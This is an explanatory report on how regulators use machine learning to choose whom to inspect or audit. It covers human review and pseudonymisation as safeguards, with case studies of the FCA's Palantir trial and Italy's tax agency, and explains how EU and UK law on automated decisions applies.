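# Human review and pseudonymised data as safeguards when regulators use machine learning

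## What is supervisory AI, and what are its two safeguards?

Supervisory AI is machine learning that a public authority uses to oversee firms or people. Machine learning here means software that finds patterns in past cases, such as audits that uncovered unpaid tax, and applies them to new ones. Authorities mostly use it to decide what to check, such as which banks to examine, which tax returns to audit or which kitchens to visit. In finance, the usual term is suptech (supervisory technology), which also covers tools that don't use machine learning.

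A model's output can be wrong, and the data used to produce it are often private. Regulators tend to address these concerns by promising that a human makes the decision and that names in the data are replaced with codes, a practice known as pseudonymisation.

### Why authorities turn to machine learning

Financial supervisors watch over banks, insurers, payment companies and securities markets. Their work runs from licensing firms and approving their owners and managers, through ongoing supervision, to the restructuring or liquidation of firms that fail (Dohotaru, Prisacaru and colleagues, *AI for Risk-Based Supervision*, World Bank, 2025). Tax agencies check that what taxpayers report is accurate and complete, which takes up close to 30% of their staff on average, according to the OECD's *Compliance management* (2025), which covers 58 tax administrations. Inspectorates issue licences and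 permits and send inspectors to check that the holders follow the rules.

These regulators all receive more material than their staff can read. *Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025), a survey of 42 financial authorities, describes supervisors who receive an auditor's report every year on each of many money-transfer and e-money firms. The reports are long and have no common format, with some arriving as scanned pages and others as slides. One authority built a tool that extracts the text, summarises it by topic and grades how well each firm complies. Its supervisors use the results to choose which firms to examine next. Tax agencies hold tax returns as well as data from electronic cash registers, banks, electronic invoices, other government departments and foreign tax authorities.

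Dohotaru and colleagues point out that even in rich countries, no supervisor can assess every risky activity at every firm. In most countries, hiring more staff is not realistic. The standard response is risk-based supervision, which concentrates staff on the highest risks. But staff still have to find those risks, and they spend much of their time collecting, validating and cross-checking data before they can exercise judgement. Machine learning could help them both find risks and prepare the data.

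Inspectorates have the same problem with physical sites. The OECD's *AI in regulatory design and delivery* describes an agency in the Italian province of Trento that pays farmers for practices such as mowing by hand but cannot visit every field. The agency used machine learning to revise its criteria for choosing which sites to inspect. A project in the Lazio region, around Rome, collected two million TripAdvisor restaurant reviews. The team sorted 5,000 of them by hand for signs of poor hygiene or food poisoning, then trained a model on that sample to find such complaints in new reviews.

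*Making suptech work* (Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 171 financial authorities in 107 countries with live suptech tools by 2024, up from 54 authorities in 2022, but adds that only a few describe the tools as integral to supervision. Kiuhan-Vásquez's *Transforming Financial Supervision with AI* reports a survey of the European Central Bank and 17 national authorities, in which 56% used predictive tools such as machine learning. Most of the authorities that rated their own progress with AI were still running pilots or making limited use of it. Tax agencies have moved further. According to the OECD, the share using AI rose from 29.8% in 2018 to 69% in 2023.

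### One case from start to finish

Take a small restaurant with a single owner, and a tax agency that uses both safeguards. Agencies differ in the details and some change the order, but a case runs roughly like this:

1. The agency collects data: the restaurant's tax return, sales totals from its cash register, and card receipts from its payment provider.
2. A separate unit replaces the identifiers. It swaps the owner's name and tax number for a code and locks away the key, the list that matches codes to names.
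3. An analyst links the records. The restaurant carries the same code in every file, so the analyst can join the files without learning whose they are.
4. The analyst runs the model, which gives the joined record a score. The OECD's *AI in Government* lists such scoring of taxpayers among the important uses of AI in tax administration.
5. The score comes out above the agency's threshold, because card receipts exceed declared sales by a wide margin. This raises a flag.
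6. Someone with access to the key restores the identity behind the code.
7. An official reviews the case and looks for an innocent explanation. Perhaps the bakery next door borrowed the card terminal for half the year.
8. The official acts or drops the case. Acting may mean a request for information, an invitation to correct the return, or an audit.

Pseudonymisation protects the owner from step 2 until step 6. Human review happens at step 7 and controls step 8. The two safeguards work mostly one after the other because an official must know who the owner is to question them or check the story about the bakery. An agency can shorten the time the owner is identifiable by having the official look at the coded record first and restore the name only if the flag still seems sound. Either way, the agency restores the name of every owner it acts against, and nobody reviews the restaurants that the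 model does not flag.

### Right flags, wrong flags and overrides

A flag is any output that marks a firm, person or transaction for attention, such as an alert, a score above a threshold or a place near the top of a ranking. In an invented example, the agency runs its model over 1,000 restaurants, of which 50 have under-declared their sales. The model flags 60 restaurants. Of these, 36 have under-declared and 24 have not, so the 24 are false positives. The model misses the other 14 under-declarers, which are false negatives. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 36 out of 60, or 60%.

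The officials then review the 60 flags and dismiss 15. Each dismissal is an override, a decision that differs from the machine's output. Changing a score or departing from the order of a ranking would also count. The override rate is 15 out of 60, or 25%. The rate alone is not enough to judge whether the officials did well. If ten of the 15 dismissed restaurants were innocent, the officials spared ten owners an audit but let five under-declarers go, and 14 innocent owners remain on the list. The officials also miss the 14 false negatives, because the machine never flagged them for review.

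Real-world figures for precision are scarce, but tax audits provide a rough substitute. The OECD reports that about 60% of audits across 40 jurisdictions between 2018 and 2023 led to an adjustment of the tax due, with large differences between countries. This rate is not a direct measure of precision, because agencies do not choose all their audits by machine and an adjustment may correct an honest mistake. False negatives are harder to count, since an agency learns of them only if it also checks cases that its model did not flag, for instance by auditing some taxpayers at random.

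### Where the person stands

When officials say there is "a human involved", they can mean different arrangements. In human-in-the-loop review, a person must decide on each flag before any action follows, so the restaurant owner gets no letter unless an official approves it. When a person is "on the loop", letters go out by default, and the official monitoring the system has to notice a wrong one in time to stop it. The system may also act alone, with a person looking at the case only if the owner complains. Some tax agencies already let software deny a claim or issue a letter by itself for certain well-defined risks.

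These positions differ in what happens when officials do nothing. If an official in the loop is too busy to review a file, the owner hears nothing, whereas if an official on the loop isn't paying attention, the letter goes out. Where people only handle complaints, the owner must spot the mistake, work out how to object and live with the consequences in the meantime. Only human-in-the-loop review really fits the assurance that a human decides.

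The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, defines oversight more broadly. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) applies the term to anyone who actively monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The EDPS considers oversight most important before an output takes effect, because a person can still prevent harm then. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) accepted lighter arrangements for low-risk uses and asked for more formal and robust ones where the risk to people is high.

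Human review is meant to prevent wrongful action, such as an audit, a debt notice or a sanction against someone who did nothing to deserve it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, is the standard warning. It used automated data matching, not machine learning, to compare tax-office income data with what welfare recipients had reported to the benefits agency. Discrepancies often led to debt notices without an adequate check. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but the EDPS recounts that many processed them without a proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

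Review can fail because of pressure from above or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Opaque models make this bias harder to resist. The Cambridge SupTech Lab, a University of Cambridge group that studies these tools, gives the example of a system that flags a seemingly legitimate payment as money laundering. To understand why, a supervisor might have to trace the result back through thousands of parameters.

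### Codes in place of names

*Pseudonymisation*, guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, explains that pseudonymisation turns one set of data into two, a coded dataset and the additional information that links the codes back to people. Anyone who holds both can rebuild the original, so the authority must keep them separate and secure. With anonymised data, by contrast, nobody can identify a person by any means reasonably likely to be used. The table shows the restaurant's data in each form, again with invented details.

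| Form of the data | Who | Where | Declared sales | Card receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Anna Berg, tax number 4471902 | 12 Mill Street | €182,400 | €240,150 |
| Pseudonymised | K7-2093 | Harbour district | €182,400 | €240,150 |
| Anonymised | 640 restaurants taken together | Whole region | €310,000 on average | €255,000 on average |

The pseudonymised row keeps the exact sums, which the model needs to detect anomalies. These sums can also reveal who the owner is. Berg's accountant would recognise them immediately, even without the key. Linking a coded record back to its person or firm, with the key or by matching it to other information, is called re-identification.

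*Schrödinger's data* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, sets out three tests for anonymous data: no combination of details singles out one individual, nobody can link the record to other data about the same person, and nobody can deduce anything specific and meaningful about an individual. Data that fails a test may still be anonymous, but it needs further analysis. The tests come from *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, which invited comments until the end of October. The coded row fails the first test because hardly any other restaurant will share both of its figures. The averages for 640 restaurants should pass, but they don't show an agency which restaurant to audit. Supervisors who mean to act on individual cases therefore choose pseudonymised data and accept that someone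 can re-identify the records.

Pseudonymisation aims to prevent needless exposure of identity. An analyst or an outside software supplier can build and run the model without knowing whose takings they are looking at. Data protection law calls the supplier a processor because it handles the data on instructions from the controller, the body that decides why and how to use the data (here the tax agency). A thief who copies the coded file but not the key also learns less. The ICO tells organisations to plan for insiders as well as outside attackers. Tax agencies evidently worry about their own staff, since 87% had systems in 2024 that automatically detect unauthorised access to data.

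Pseudonymisation does not make a flag more accurate. If the model does not use names, Anna Berg gets the same score as K7-2093 that she would have got under her own name. Human review does not protect her privacy, and it usually means one more person sees her information.

### Data on firms and data on people

Data protection law covers "natural persons", the legal term for human beings, so a company's balance sheet mostly falls outside it. Supervisors have other reasons to protect company data, chiefly commercial secrecy and the damage a leak can do in the market. In France, five public bodies pool tax and social security data in a project called Signaux Faibles ("weak signals"). Every quarter, its algorithm lists companies likely to become insolvent within eighteen months so that officials can offer help. About 1,000 authorised civil servants can see the list. If it leaked, suppliers and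 lenders might cut off a company named on it and cause the failure that officials hoped to prevent, even if the prediction had been wrong.

The two kinds of data overlap. The restaurant's accounts also show Anna Berg's income. Larger firms' files contain a lot of information about people too. One financial authority in Prenio's survey is developing a tool that analyses board minutes to measure, among other things, how far each director dominates the discussion.

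Codes also protect some firms better than others. A restaurant can be hard to identify among thousands of others if the reader does not know its figures, but any supervisor, and most financial journalists, would recognise a country's largest bank from the size of its balance sheet.

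## How do regulators apply the safeguards today?

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how financial firms in Britain treat their customers and behave in markets. It oversees 42,000 firms, according to FStech's *Palantir wins FCA contract to analyse sensitive UK data*, and has about 5,500 staff. Its use of AI has grown fast and Members of Parliament keep questioning its executives about it, so outsiders can follow its practice more closely than that of most supervisors. The FCA promises that humans will make the decisions. To protect privacy, it relies on contracts, encryption and limits on access, and it apparently left people's names in the data in its best-known trial. Italy's revenue agency, by contrast, works under rules that provide for both human intervention and pseudonymisation.

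### From speech-to-text to an "agentic regulator"

In reply to a freedom of information request in May 2023, the FCA said it used AI only to turn speech into text and in a few proofs of concept, which are small trials of whether a tool can do a job. The trials covered search by meaning, the detection of images inside documents, and a model that helped staff prioritise their work. None had gone into wider use. The FCA also mentioned a language-processing platform that ranked documents to help a small number of staff decide which to review first, which was already a kind of flagging.

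Three years later the volumes were much larger. On 24 March 2026 Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, told the Treasury Committee, the MPs who scrutinise financial regulators, that the FCA's systems process over 53 million intelligence records a day (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). That is nearly 10,000 records a day for each employee, so staff can only look at those the software picks out.

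The data the FCA uses includes more than 20,000 social media sources. Its software links addresses and works out which records belong to the same person or firm, a process called entity resolution. The FCA uses these links to map networks of suspected fraud. Neural networks do some of the linking, as Rusu explained in The Asian Banker's *UK's FCA sharpens AI oversight as banks deploy models at scale*. If the software merges two people who share a name, one of them will appear to have the other's associates, and a reviewer can only notice the mistake by checking the original records.

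The FCA also monitors trading. *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026), a speech by its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, gives a figure of a billion rows of data a day. Rathi said the FCA was exploring agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets. Three weeks later, according to a transcript published by UK Parliament, he told MPs that agents in the experiment process and test the trading data, then automatically go back to firms to have errors corrected. This lets case officers get to the high-risk material sooner.

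No official approves each of those automatic queries, so they don't fit the promise that a human decides. The stakes are low, and few people would want an official to sign off every request to correct a trade report. But the example shows that the FCA is already trying out arrangements in which people at most monitor the system.

The FCA's work programme for 2026/27 formally commits it to keeping human decision-making "at the core of regulatory actions", in the words of Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation*. Under the programme, the FCA plans to use generative AI to review documents and support supervision, and to build a tool that speeds up the approval of firms. A July notice, the FCA's *SREP (Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process) AI POC* (2026), concerns a trial of AI support for its Financial Resilience Department's reviews of firms. In October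 the FCA announced that it would become an "agentic regulator". Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* describes a plan to automate more supervisory work, analyse what firms are doing and step in faster when something looks wrong.

In a speech drafted for the City of London's annual City Dinner on 22 October, Rathi set out how AI agents and human specialists could divide the work. According to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews*, agents could review cases, combine firms' returns with other intelligence, and point staff to gaps or worrying details. Human specialists would still judge possible market manipulation by AI and assess risks to the wider financial system. The draft gave no timetable.

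This leaves humans a smaller role than it may seem. Manipulation by AI and threats to the whole system are rare and difficult questions. Most casework consists of smaller decisions, such as whether to ask a firm for more information or close a file. The work programme's promise covers regulatory actions, and closing a file may not count as one. If an agent reviews a case and finds nothing worrying, a specialist may never look at it. Even when an official decides, the agent will have chosen what goes into the file, which is itself a problem.

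Rathi told MPs in July that a regulator needs tighter controls on AI agents than some of the firms it oversees. A regulator's decisions can take away people's livelihoods, so it needs audit trails and must be able to explain itself in court and to Parliament. Rathi accepted that this might slow the FCA down, but said it could not do its job without moving fast in this direction.

The workload explains much of the hurry. The FCA expects to take over anti-money-laundering supervision of about 60,000 legal, accountancy and company service businesses, in phases from late 2028. John Glen, an MP on the committee, put the current number at 16,000. In March, he asked how the FCA could stay proportionate across such a range. Steve Smart, an FCA executive director for enforcement and market oversight, replied that it would rely on data and technology to find harm.

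### What the FCA bought from Palantir

In early 2026 the FCA tested software from Palantir, an American company whose products combine and search large collections of data. Palantir also works for Britain's Ministry of Defence, its National Health Service (NHS) and, as Rusu understood it, 13 police forces. According to the award notice (FCA, 2026), bidding closed on 16 December 2025 and the £375,001 contract ran from 30 January to 29 May 2026.

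Officials told MPs that the trial would last 12 weeks, but those dates are 17 weeks apart. FStech's figure of more than £30,000 a week fits only the 12-week period. The other five weeks may have covered setting up and closing down. The Star's *Britain's FCA defends Palantir contract award before lawmakers* (2026) explains that there were several bidders and that Rusu called the process "blind", meaning that the FCA did not know whose bid was winning.

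The FCA wanted enterprise search, a single way to search everything an organisation holds, from tables to emails and scanned letters. Its 2023 trial of search by meaning had a similar aim. Ian Phoenix, the FCA's director of data, technology and information, stressed in a statement quoted by The Stack that the trial was "not the introduction of an operational AI system".

On that description, human review is built in, because an investigator types a query, reads the results and decides what to do. This review is hard to measure, because the tool flags a document by its place in the results and an investigator overrides that flag by scrolling past. The FCA cannot calculate an override rate unless it records which documents investigators open and discard.

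### "All FCA datasets"

In the notice, the FCA said it wanted proof that a supplier could provide search "across all FCA datasets". Yuan Yang, another MP on the committee, asked Rusu whether Palantir would work across all of them. Rusu said no, and that Palantir would have access only to the records that the FCA put into the trial's infrastructure, which the FCA controlled. Yang asked which records those were, and Rusu said they were "all the information that we use to identify financial crime".

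The notice and the testimony are compatible, because the notice describes what the tool should eventually be able to do and Rusu was describing what the FCA would load for the trial. The trial data is narrower but still very broad. Rusu confirmed to Yang that it included the names and addresses of people whose payments were under scrutiny for money laundering. TLT's *FCA turns to AI to fight fraud*, a law firm's note on the contract, lists communications, complaints, reports of suspected crime and suspicious activity reports, which banks and other firms file when they think a customer may be laundering money. Many of the people in such files will have done nothing wrong, including some who complained about a firm and some whose bank reported them out of caution.

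The two accounts also differ on how the system would work. The notice refers to a "federated data or virtualisation layer", which would normally let staff search each dataset where it is already stored. Rusu described records going into a separate store for the trial. A separate store makes it easier to limit what the supplier's software can reach and to delete everything afterwards, but a second copy of very sensitive material exists while the trial runs.

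### The controls on the supplier

Rusu and Phoenix listed a series of controls. The table sets each one beside what it leaves open.

| Control | What the FCA said | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal role | Palantir is a processor and the FCA remains the controller | Palantir has to keep to its instructions |
| Encryption | The FCA controls the keys | Search software normally has to read the data in decrypted form |
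| Location | All data stay in the UK | A foreign parent company may still answer to foreign law |
| Staff | Only people with security clearance; the contract covers the Official Secrets Act | Some people can presumably reach the system |
| Separation | The data sit in their own storage, with no link to Palantir's other government work | Outsiders have no way to check |
| Deletion | The FCA will get confirmation that all data are destroyed | Whether that confirmation arrived |

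Together, these measures make casual misuse unlikely, but the testimony is less clear about what "access" means. Rusu told MPs that Palantir would have access to all the FCA's financial crime information, and then that it would not have access to the underlying intelligence, because only its platform and software would process it. He probably meant that Palantir's programs could read the records but its employees were not supposed to. If so, the protection depends on how the FCA set up the system and on Palantir following the contract.

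Rusu also said that the CLOUD Act does not apply, but did not tell MPs why. This American law lets US authorities order US companies to produce data they control, wherever they store it. Storing the data in Britain would not be enough to exempt it, though the FCA's control of the encryption keys might help.

Yang asked what independent oversight there was of Palantir's use of the data. Rusu pointed to the terms of the contract, the FCA's supplier management teams and its control over the architecture, all of which are in-house or contractual. Jim Dickson, also on the committee, asked whether the FCA could be certain that Palantir would not keep any data for its own purposes. Rathi replied that this would break the contract and the law, but that no major public body could be 100% certain of every supplier.

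Some MPs worried more about dependence. Glen asked what would stop Palantir from becoming a monopoly across government. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) reports that in June a different group of MPs called the company's growing presence an "unacceptable point of weakness" and urged ministers to use a break clause in its NHS contract. Dependence also weakens the other controls, since an authority that cannot easily replace a supplier has less power to hold it to its instructions. Rathi answered that leaving Palantir out would have lowered the trial's quality.

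### Did the FCA replace the names?

Officials did not mention pseudonymisation among the controls they described to MPs in March, and their other answers suggest that the FCA did not use it. Rusu confirmed that names and addresses were in scope, and entity resolution works largely by comparing such details. The FCA's control of the encryption keys is a different protection. Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the key, but once the software decrypts a record to search it, the record contains the full name.

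The FCA would have had practical reasons to leave the names in. Codes can link a person's tax files because each file carries the same tax number, but intelligence reports identify people less consistently. One may mention "Jon Smith" and another "John Smyth" at the same address. If the FCA replaced each spelling with its own code, the software could no longer detect the resemblance. Names also appear in the text of emails and complaint letters, where it is hard to remove them all. The FCA could have matched the records itself and given Palantir the coded result, but then it would have done part of the job it wanted to test.

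Another option would have been synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. TLT reports that legal and privacy experts questioned the use of real, live data in something described as a trial. Rusu told the same hearing that the FCA supplies synthetic data to firms that want to improve their checks for money laundering and sanctions. Smart said the pilot was meant to find out what value Palantir adds, and synthetic data might not have shown this because artificial records contain only the patterns someone put there. Starting with synthetic data and then moving to a limited set of real files would have answered much of the criticism.

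A data protection impact assessment would show whether the FCA considered any of this. British law requires one before an organisation uses personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk, but the organisation does not have to publish it. Officials did not mention an assessment when MPs questioned them about the trial in March, and there is no sign that the FCA has published one.

The contract's end date passed on 29 May, but the public still does not know what the trial found, whether Palantir confirmed the deletion, or whether the FCA plans to buy the system. In July Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, asked about the relationship with Palantir and how the FCA protects its data. Rathi replied in general terms, citing cyber-security, data governance, data protection law and several internal lines of defence. He did not say whether the trial had worked or whether the data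 were gone, and argued that fighting financial crime would require faster sharing of data between regulators, banks and telecoms companies. Investment Week's *Treasury Committee probes FCA leadership on whistleblower enquiry and Palantir relationship* (2026) reports that the committee was still asking about Palantir on 13 October.

### Italy puts both safeguards into its rules

Like the FCA, Italy's revenue agency, the Agenzia delle Entrate, has to search a huge store of financial information for a small number of people worth checking. Banks report to it on their customers' accounts, including balances and total payments in and out. The agency can compare these with tax returns and other records to find, for example, someone whose account grows much faster than their declared income could explain.

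The 2019 budget law allows the agency to connect the bank data with its other databases to work out which signs point to tax evasion. The law provides for pseudonymisation in this work and requires an impact assessment, on which the agency must consult Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. A 2022 finance ministry decree sets out the details, and the Garante gave opinions on the plans.

The decree distinguishes an analysis dataset from a control dataset. Analysts use the analysis dataset to look for patterns and develop risk criteria. The control dataset contains the taxpayers who meet at least one of those criteria, and the agency may check them or encourage them to correct their returns. As in the restaurant example, pseudonymisation protects people mainly during the analysis. After that, they depend on officials to assess a case before the agency acts on it.

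The same Italian rules also restrict some data protection rights for taxpayers, including the right to see what the agency holds about them for this purpose, because people who knew they were on the list could hide evidence. Taxpayers therefore have little chance to spot a mistake before an official does, which makes the official's review more important.

Italy's approach has a clear advantage over the FCA's assurances in the Palantir trial. An outside authority examined the plans, and the safeguards are set out in published rules rather than in a contract and answers to MPs. The Italian tax agency's task is also easier in one respect, because Italian tax records include a personal tax code. But nobody can tell from a rule requiring human intervention how carefully officials look at each case.

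### Two banking supervisors

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, uses AI mostly to help its staff read documents. Its tool Athena lets supervisors search and analyse large collections of documents about banks. Heimdall processes the questionnaires that banks submit when they appoint new directors and flags answers that may need attention. The ECB presents such tools as support for supervisors, who remain responsible for the judgement.

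Pseudonymisation is of little use in work like Heimdall's, because the supervisor is judging whether a particular person is fit to help run a bank. The ECB can still restrict who opens the file.

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, has taken part in research on a different kind of tool: neural networks trained on payments between banks to learn normal flows and flag unusual ones. The researchers inserted artificial bank runs into real payment data and found that the networks could detect the unexpected changes. This is better evidence than a description of a tool, because the researchers knew which events the networks should detect. However, the experiment tested only the networks, not whether a supervisor would recognise a real warning or dismiss a false one.

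### Promises and evidence

The FCA publishes some figures on how technology has affected its work. Rathi told MPs in March that the FCA used to have around 570 financial promotions a year changed or taken down. With the help of technology, the number rose to 20,000 a couple of years ago, and it was 10,000 last year. The figures don't show how many promotions the software flagged wrongly or how often staff disagreed with it.

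The FCA asks firms for better evidence. In July its deputy chief executive, Sarah Pritchard, praised a firm that had noticed that customers with mobility needs were being refused credit automatically more often than it expected. The firm found the problem by comparing the results of its automated decisions for different groups of customers. It traced the refusals to a rule that rejected people whose main income was benefits, and fixed the rule. A regulator could publish the same sort of comparison for its own flags, along with how often staff override them and the results of checks on cases the software did not flag.

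The surveys of supervisors described earlier mostly count tools and pilots, so they are little help in judging whether the safeguards work. The table compares what the authorities in this section promise with the evidence they have published.

| Authority | Human review | Protection of identity | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA, general use of AI | Human decisions at the core of regulatory actions; specialists keep the hardest judgements | Security, data governance and data protection law | Data volumes and numbers of promotions changed or removed |
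| FCA, Palantir trial | Implied, since staff run the searches | Processor contract, FCA-held keys, UK hosting, cleared staff, deletion; no stated pseudonymisation | Award notice and testimony; no published result |
| Agenzia delle Entrate | Officials intervene before the agency acts | Pseudonymised data for risk analysis | Law, decree and the Garante's opinions |
| ECB | Supervisors keep the judgement | Names needed to assess directors | Descriptions of its tools |
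| DNB, payments research | Outside the experiment | Data describe flows between banks | Test with artificial bank runs |

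## When does the law count human review as real?

In Europe, human review counts in law only if the reviewer weighed the case before the authority acted and had the power to change the result. If an official approves every flag without reading it, the decisions still count as automated. No general rule requires a human to decide, but data protection law restricts certain decisions made without genuine human involvement. A regulator that promises human review is therefore also claiming, usually without saying so, that these restrictions do not apply.

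### Article 22, condition by condition

The main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In the leading judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) set out three conditions that must all be met for the right to apply.

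There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court reads the word broadly. It covers formal acts such as tax assessments, other measures that affect someone, and even the calculation of a score.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Such processing includes profiling, in which software uses personal data to assess things like a person's reliability, behaviour or economic situation. A tax agency that scores individual taxpayers for risk is profiling them. In guidelines adopted in 2018, Europe's privacy regulators warned that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

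Finally, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. A tax bill, a fine or the loss of a licence has legal effects because it changes someone's rights or duties. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision with similarly significant effects.

If all three conditions hold, the organisation may not make the decision unless an exception applies. The Court calls this a prohibition in principle, so it binds the organisation even if nobody complains. The exceptions are necessity for a contract, explicit consent, and a law that authorises the decision and protects the person. A tax agency has no contract with taxpayers and can hardly rely on the consent of people who cannot refuse, so it needs a law. The preamble lists monitoring fraud and tax evasion as an area where countries may pass such a law.

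An EU country can therefore let its tax agency automate even important decisions, but it must provide safeguards. According to the Court, these must include the right to have a human step in, to give one's side and to challenge the decision. The agency must also use sound statistical methods, minimise errors and prevent discrimination. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22, but EU countries may exempt their public authorities from such fines.

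### A flag that only opens an inspection

Suppose no official had looked at Anna Berg's flag and the software had put her restaurant straight on the audit list. The score is automated profiling, and since *OQ v Land Hessen* a score can count as a decision. It is unclear whether the effect on her would be serious enough.

The agency would argue that an audit settles nothing. Berg already has to keep records and show them to tax officials on request, and the auditor may find that she owes no more than she declared. Berg would answer that an audit costs her days of work and an accountant's fees, and obliges her to answer specific questions by a deadline. *OQ v Land Hessen* does not resolve this, because a refused loan is a final outcome and an audit is only a step towards one. Much depends on what follows the flag:

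| What happens if no person steps in | Legal or similarly significant effect? |
|---|---|
| An analyst reads the file | No, the owner notices nothing |
| A hygiene inspector visits earlier than planned | Probably not, since inspectors may visit at any time |
| The agency opens a full tax audit | Arguable |
| The agency withholds a refund during the check | Probably, if the owner needs the money |
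| The agency issues a tax bill or a penalty | Yes |

On this reading, much of the selection done by supervisory AI is either outside Article 22 or borderline. A regulator whose officials review every flag before an inspection may be doing more than Article 22 requires.

### When staff nearly always follow the score

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA ruling, after the German credit agency involved. A lender turned down the applicant, OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase what she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only produced information and that its customers made the decisions.

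The CJEU disagreed. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court held that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22 when a lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the agency could avoid the rule by saying that it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain a score whose workings it did not know.

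The outcome depended on that finding about the banks' behaviour (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If banks had often lent to people with low scores, SCHUFA might have won. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the ruling to mean that human involvement at the banks made no difference, because staff followed the scores anyway. That goes a little further than the judgment, since the Court did not examine how bank employees handled a low score.

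A regulator that follows a score in almost all cases has an override rate close to zero, though the Court set no threshold. In the restaurant example, officials dismissed 15 of 60 flags, which is hard to describe as following the score in almost all cases. If they had dismissed only one, a judge would have good reason to ask whether the officials had really made the decisions. But a low override rate does not prove that officials were inattentive, because careful officials would also have dismissed just one flag if the other 59 were right. A regulator with a low override rate therefore needs records of what its officials looked at and why they agreed with the score.

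A tax agency could also try to distinguish its case from SCHUFA's, where one organisation produced the score and another acted on it. An agency that does both can explain its own scores, so the gap in protection that worried the Court is smaller. But the Court relied mainly on the score's determining role in the decision, and a score can also play that role within a single agency. The closest parallel to SCHUFA would be a tax agency that scores people and passes the results to a benefits agency, which then stops payments. A supplier that only runs the software for the tax agency is a processor, so the agency would remain responsible for the score.

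Even if its staff never override a flag, a regulator could still argue that the flag's effects are not significant enough for Article 22 to apply. In SCHUFA's case people were refused loans, whereas a flag that leads only to an inspection may fall outside the article.

### What the reviewer must do, and what people can ask

The Court gave a fuller account of human review in 2022, in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19). Under an EU directive, airlines send booking records to national units that look for terrorists and serious criminals. Software compares the records with databases and criteria for suspicious travel. Because many of the hits are wrong, a person must review each one before the unit passes it on to the police or another authority.

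The Court held that countries must give these reviewers clear and precise criteria, so that they can identify false hits and avoid discrimination. Reviewers must document their work so that it can be checked later. If a reviewer disagrees with the machine, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion. A court hearing a challenge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program works.

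The judges also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human review. Such a system could make individual review pointless, because a reviewer may be unable to find out why it produced a hit. The ruling would arguably still allow a model that staff train, test and then leave unchanged, but not one that retrains itself every night.

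These requirements come from the passenger-records directive and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so they do not bind a tax agency directly. They are still the best available guide to what the Court expects of a reviewer, because tax agencies and the authorities that check passenger records both screen a large population, almost all of it innocent, for a few people worth a closer look.

Another ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 2025), concerned the explanation a person is owed. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that someone in this position can demand a clear account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, but it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Berg, for instance, might learn that the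 model would not have flagged her if her card receipts had been €20,000 lower. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the disputed information to the privacy regulator or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

This right to an explanation applies to automated decisions under Article 22. If an official genuinely reviewed the flag and made the decision, Berg cannot rely on this right. National law can also limit access to such information, as Italian law does for taxpayers under analysis.

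The EU may soon amend the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes that would reword Article 22, mainly to make the contract exception easier for companies to use. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that governments agreed their position on the package in October 2026, and that talks could not begin until the European Parliament had settled its own.

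### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. Tighter restrictions remain for especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

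Under the new test, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, because reviewers find complex profiles hard to question. Ministers can also make regulations stating that certain kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful. Britain's Data Protection Act has separate rules for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), and these now contain the same test.

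The most detailed guidance is a draft, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). ADM stands for automated decision-making. The draft recommends that reviewers:

- assess the case at a point where they can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
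- take into account the data behind the decision.

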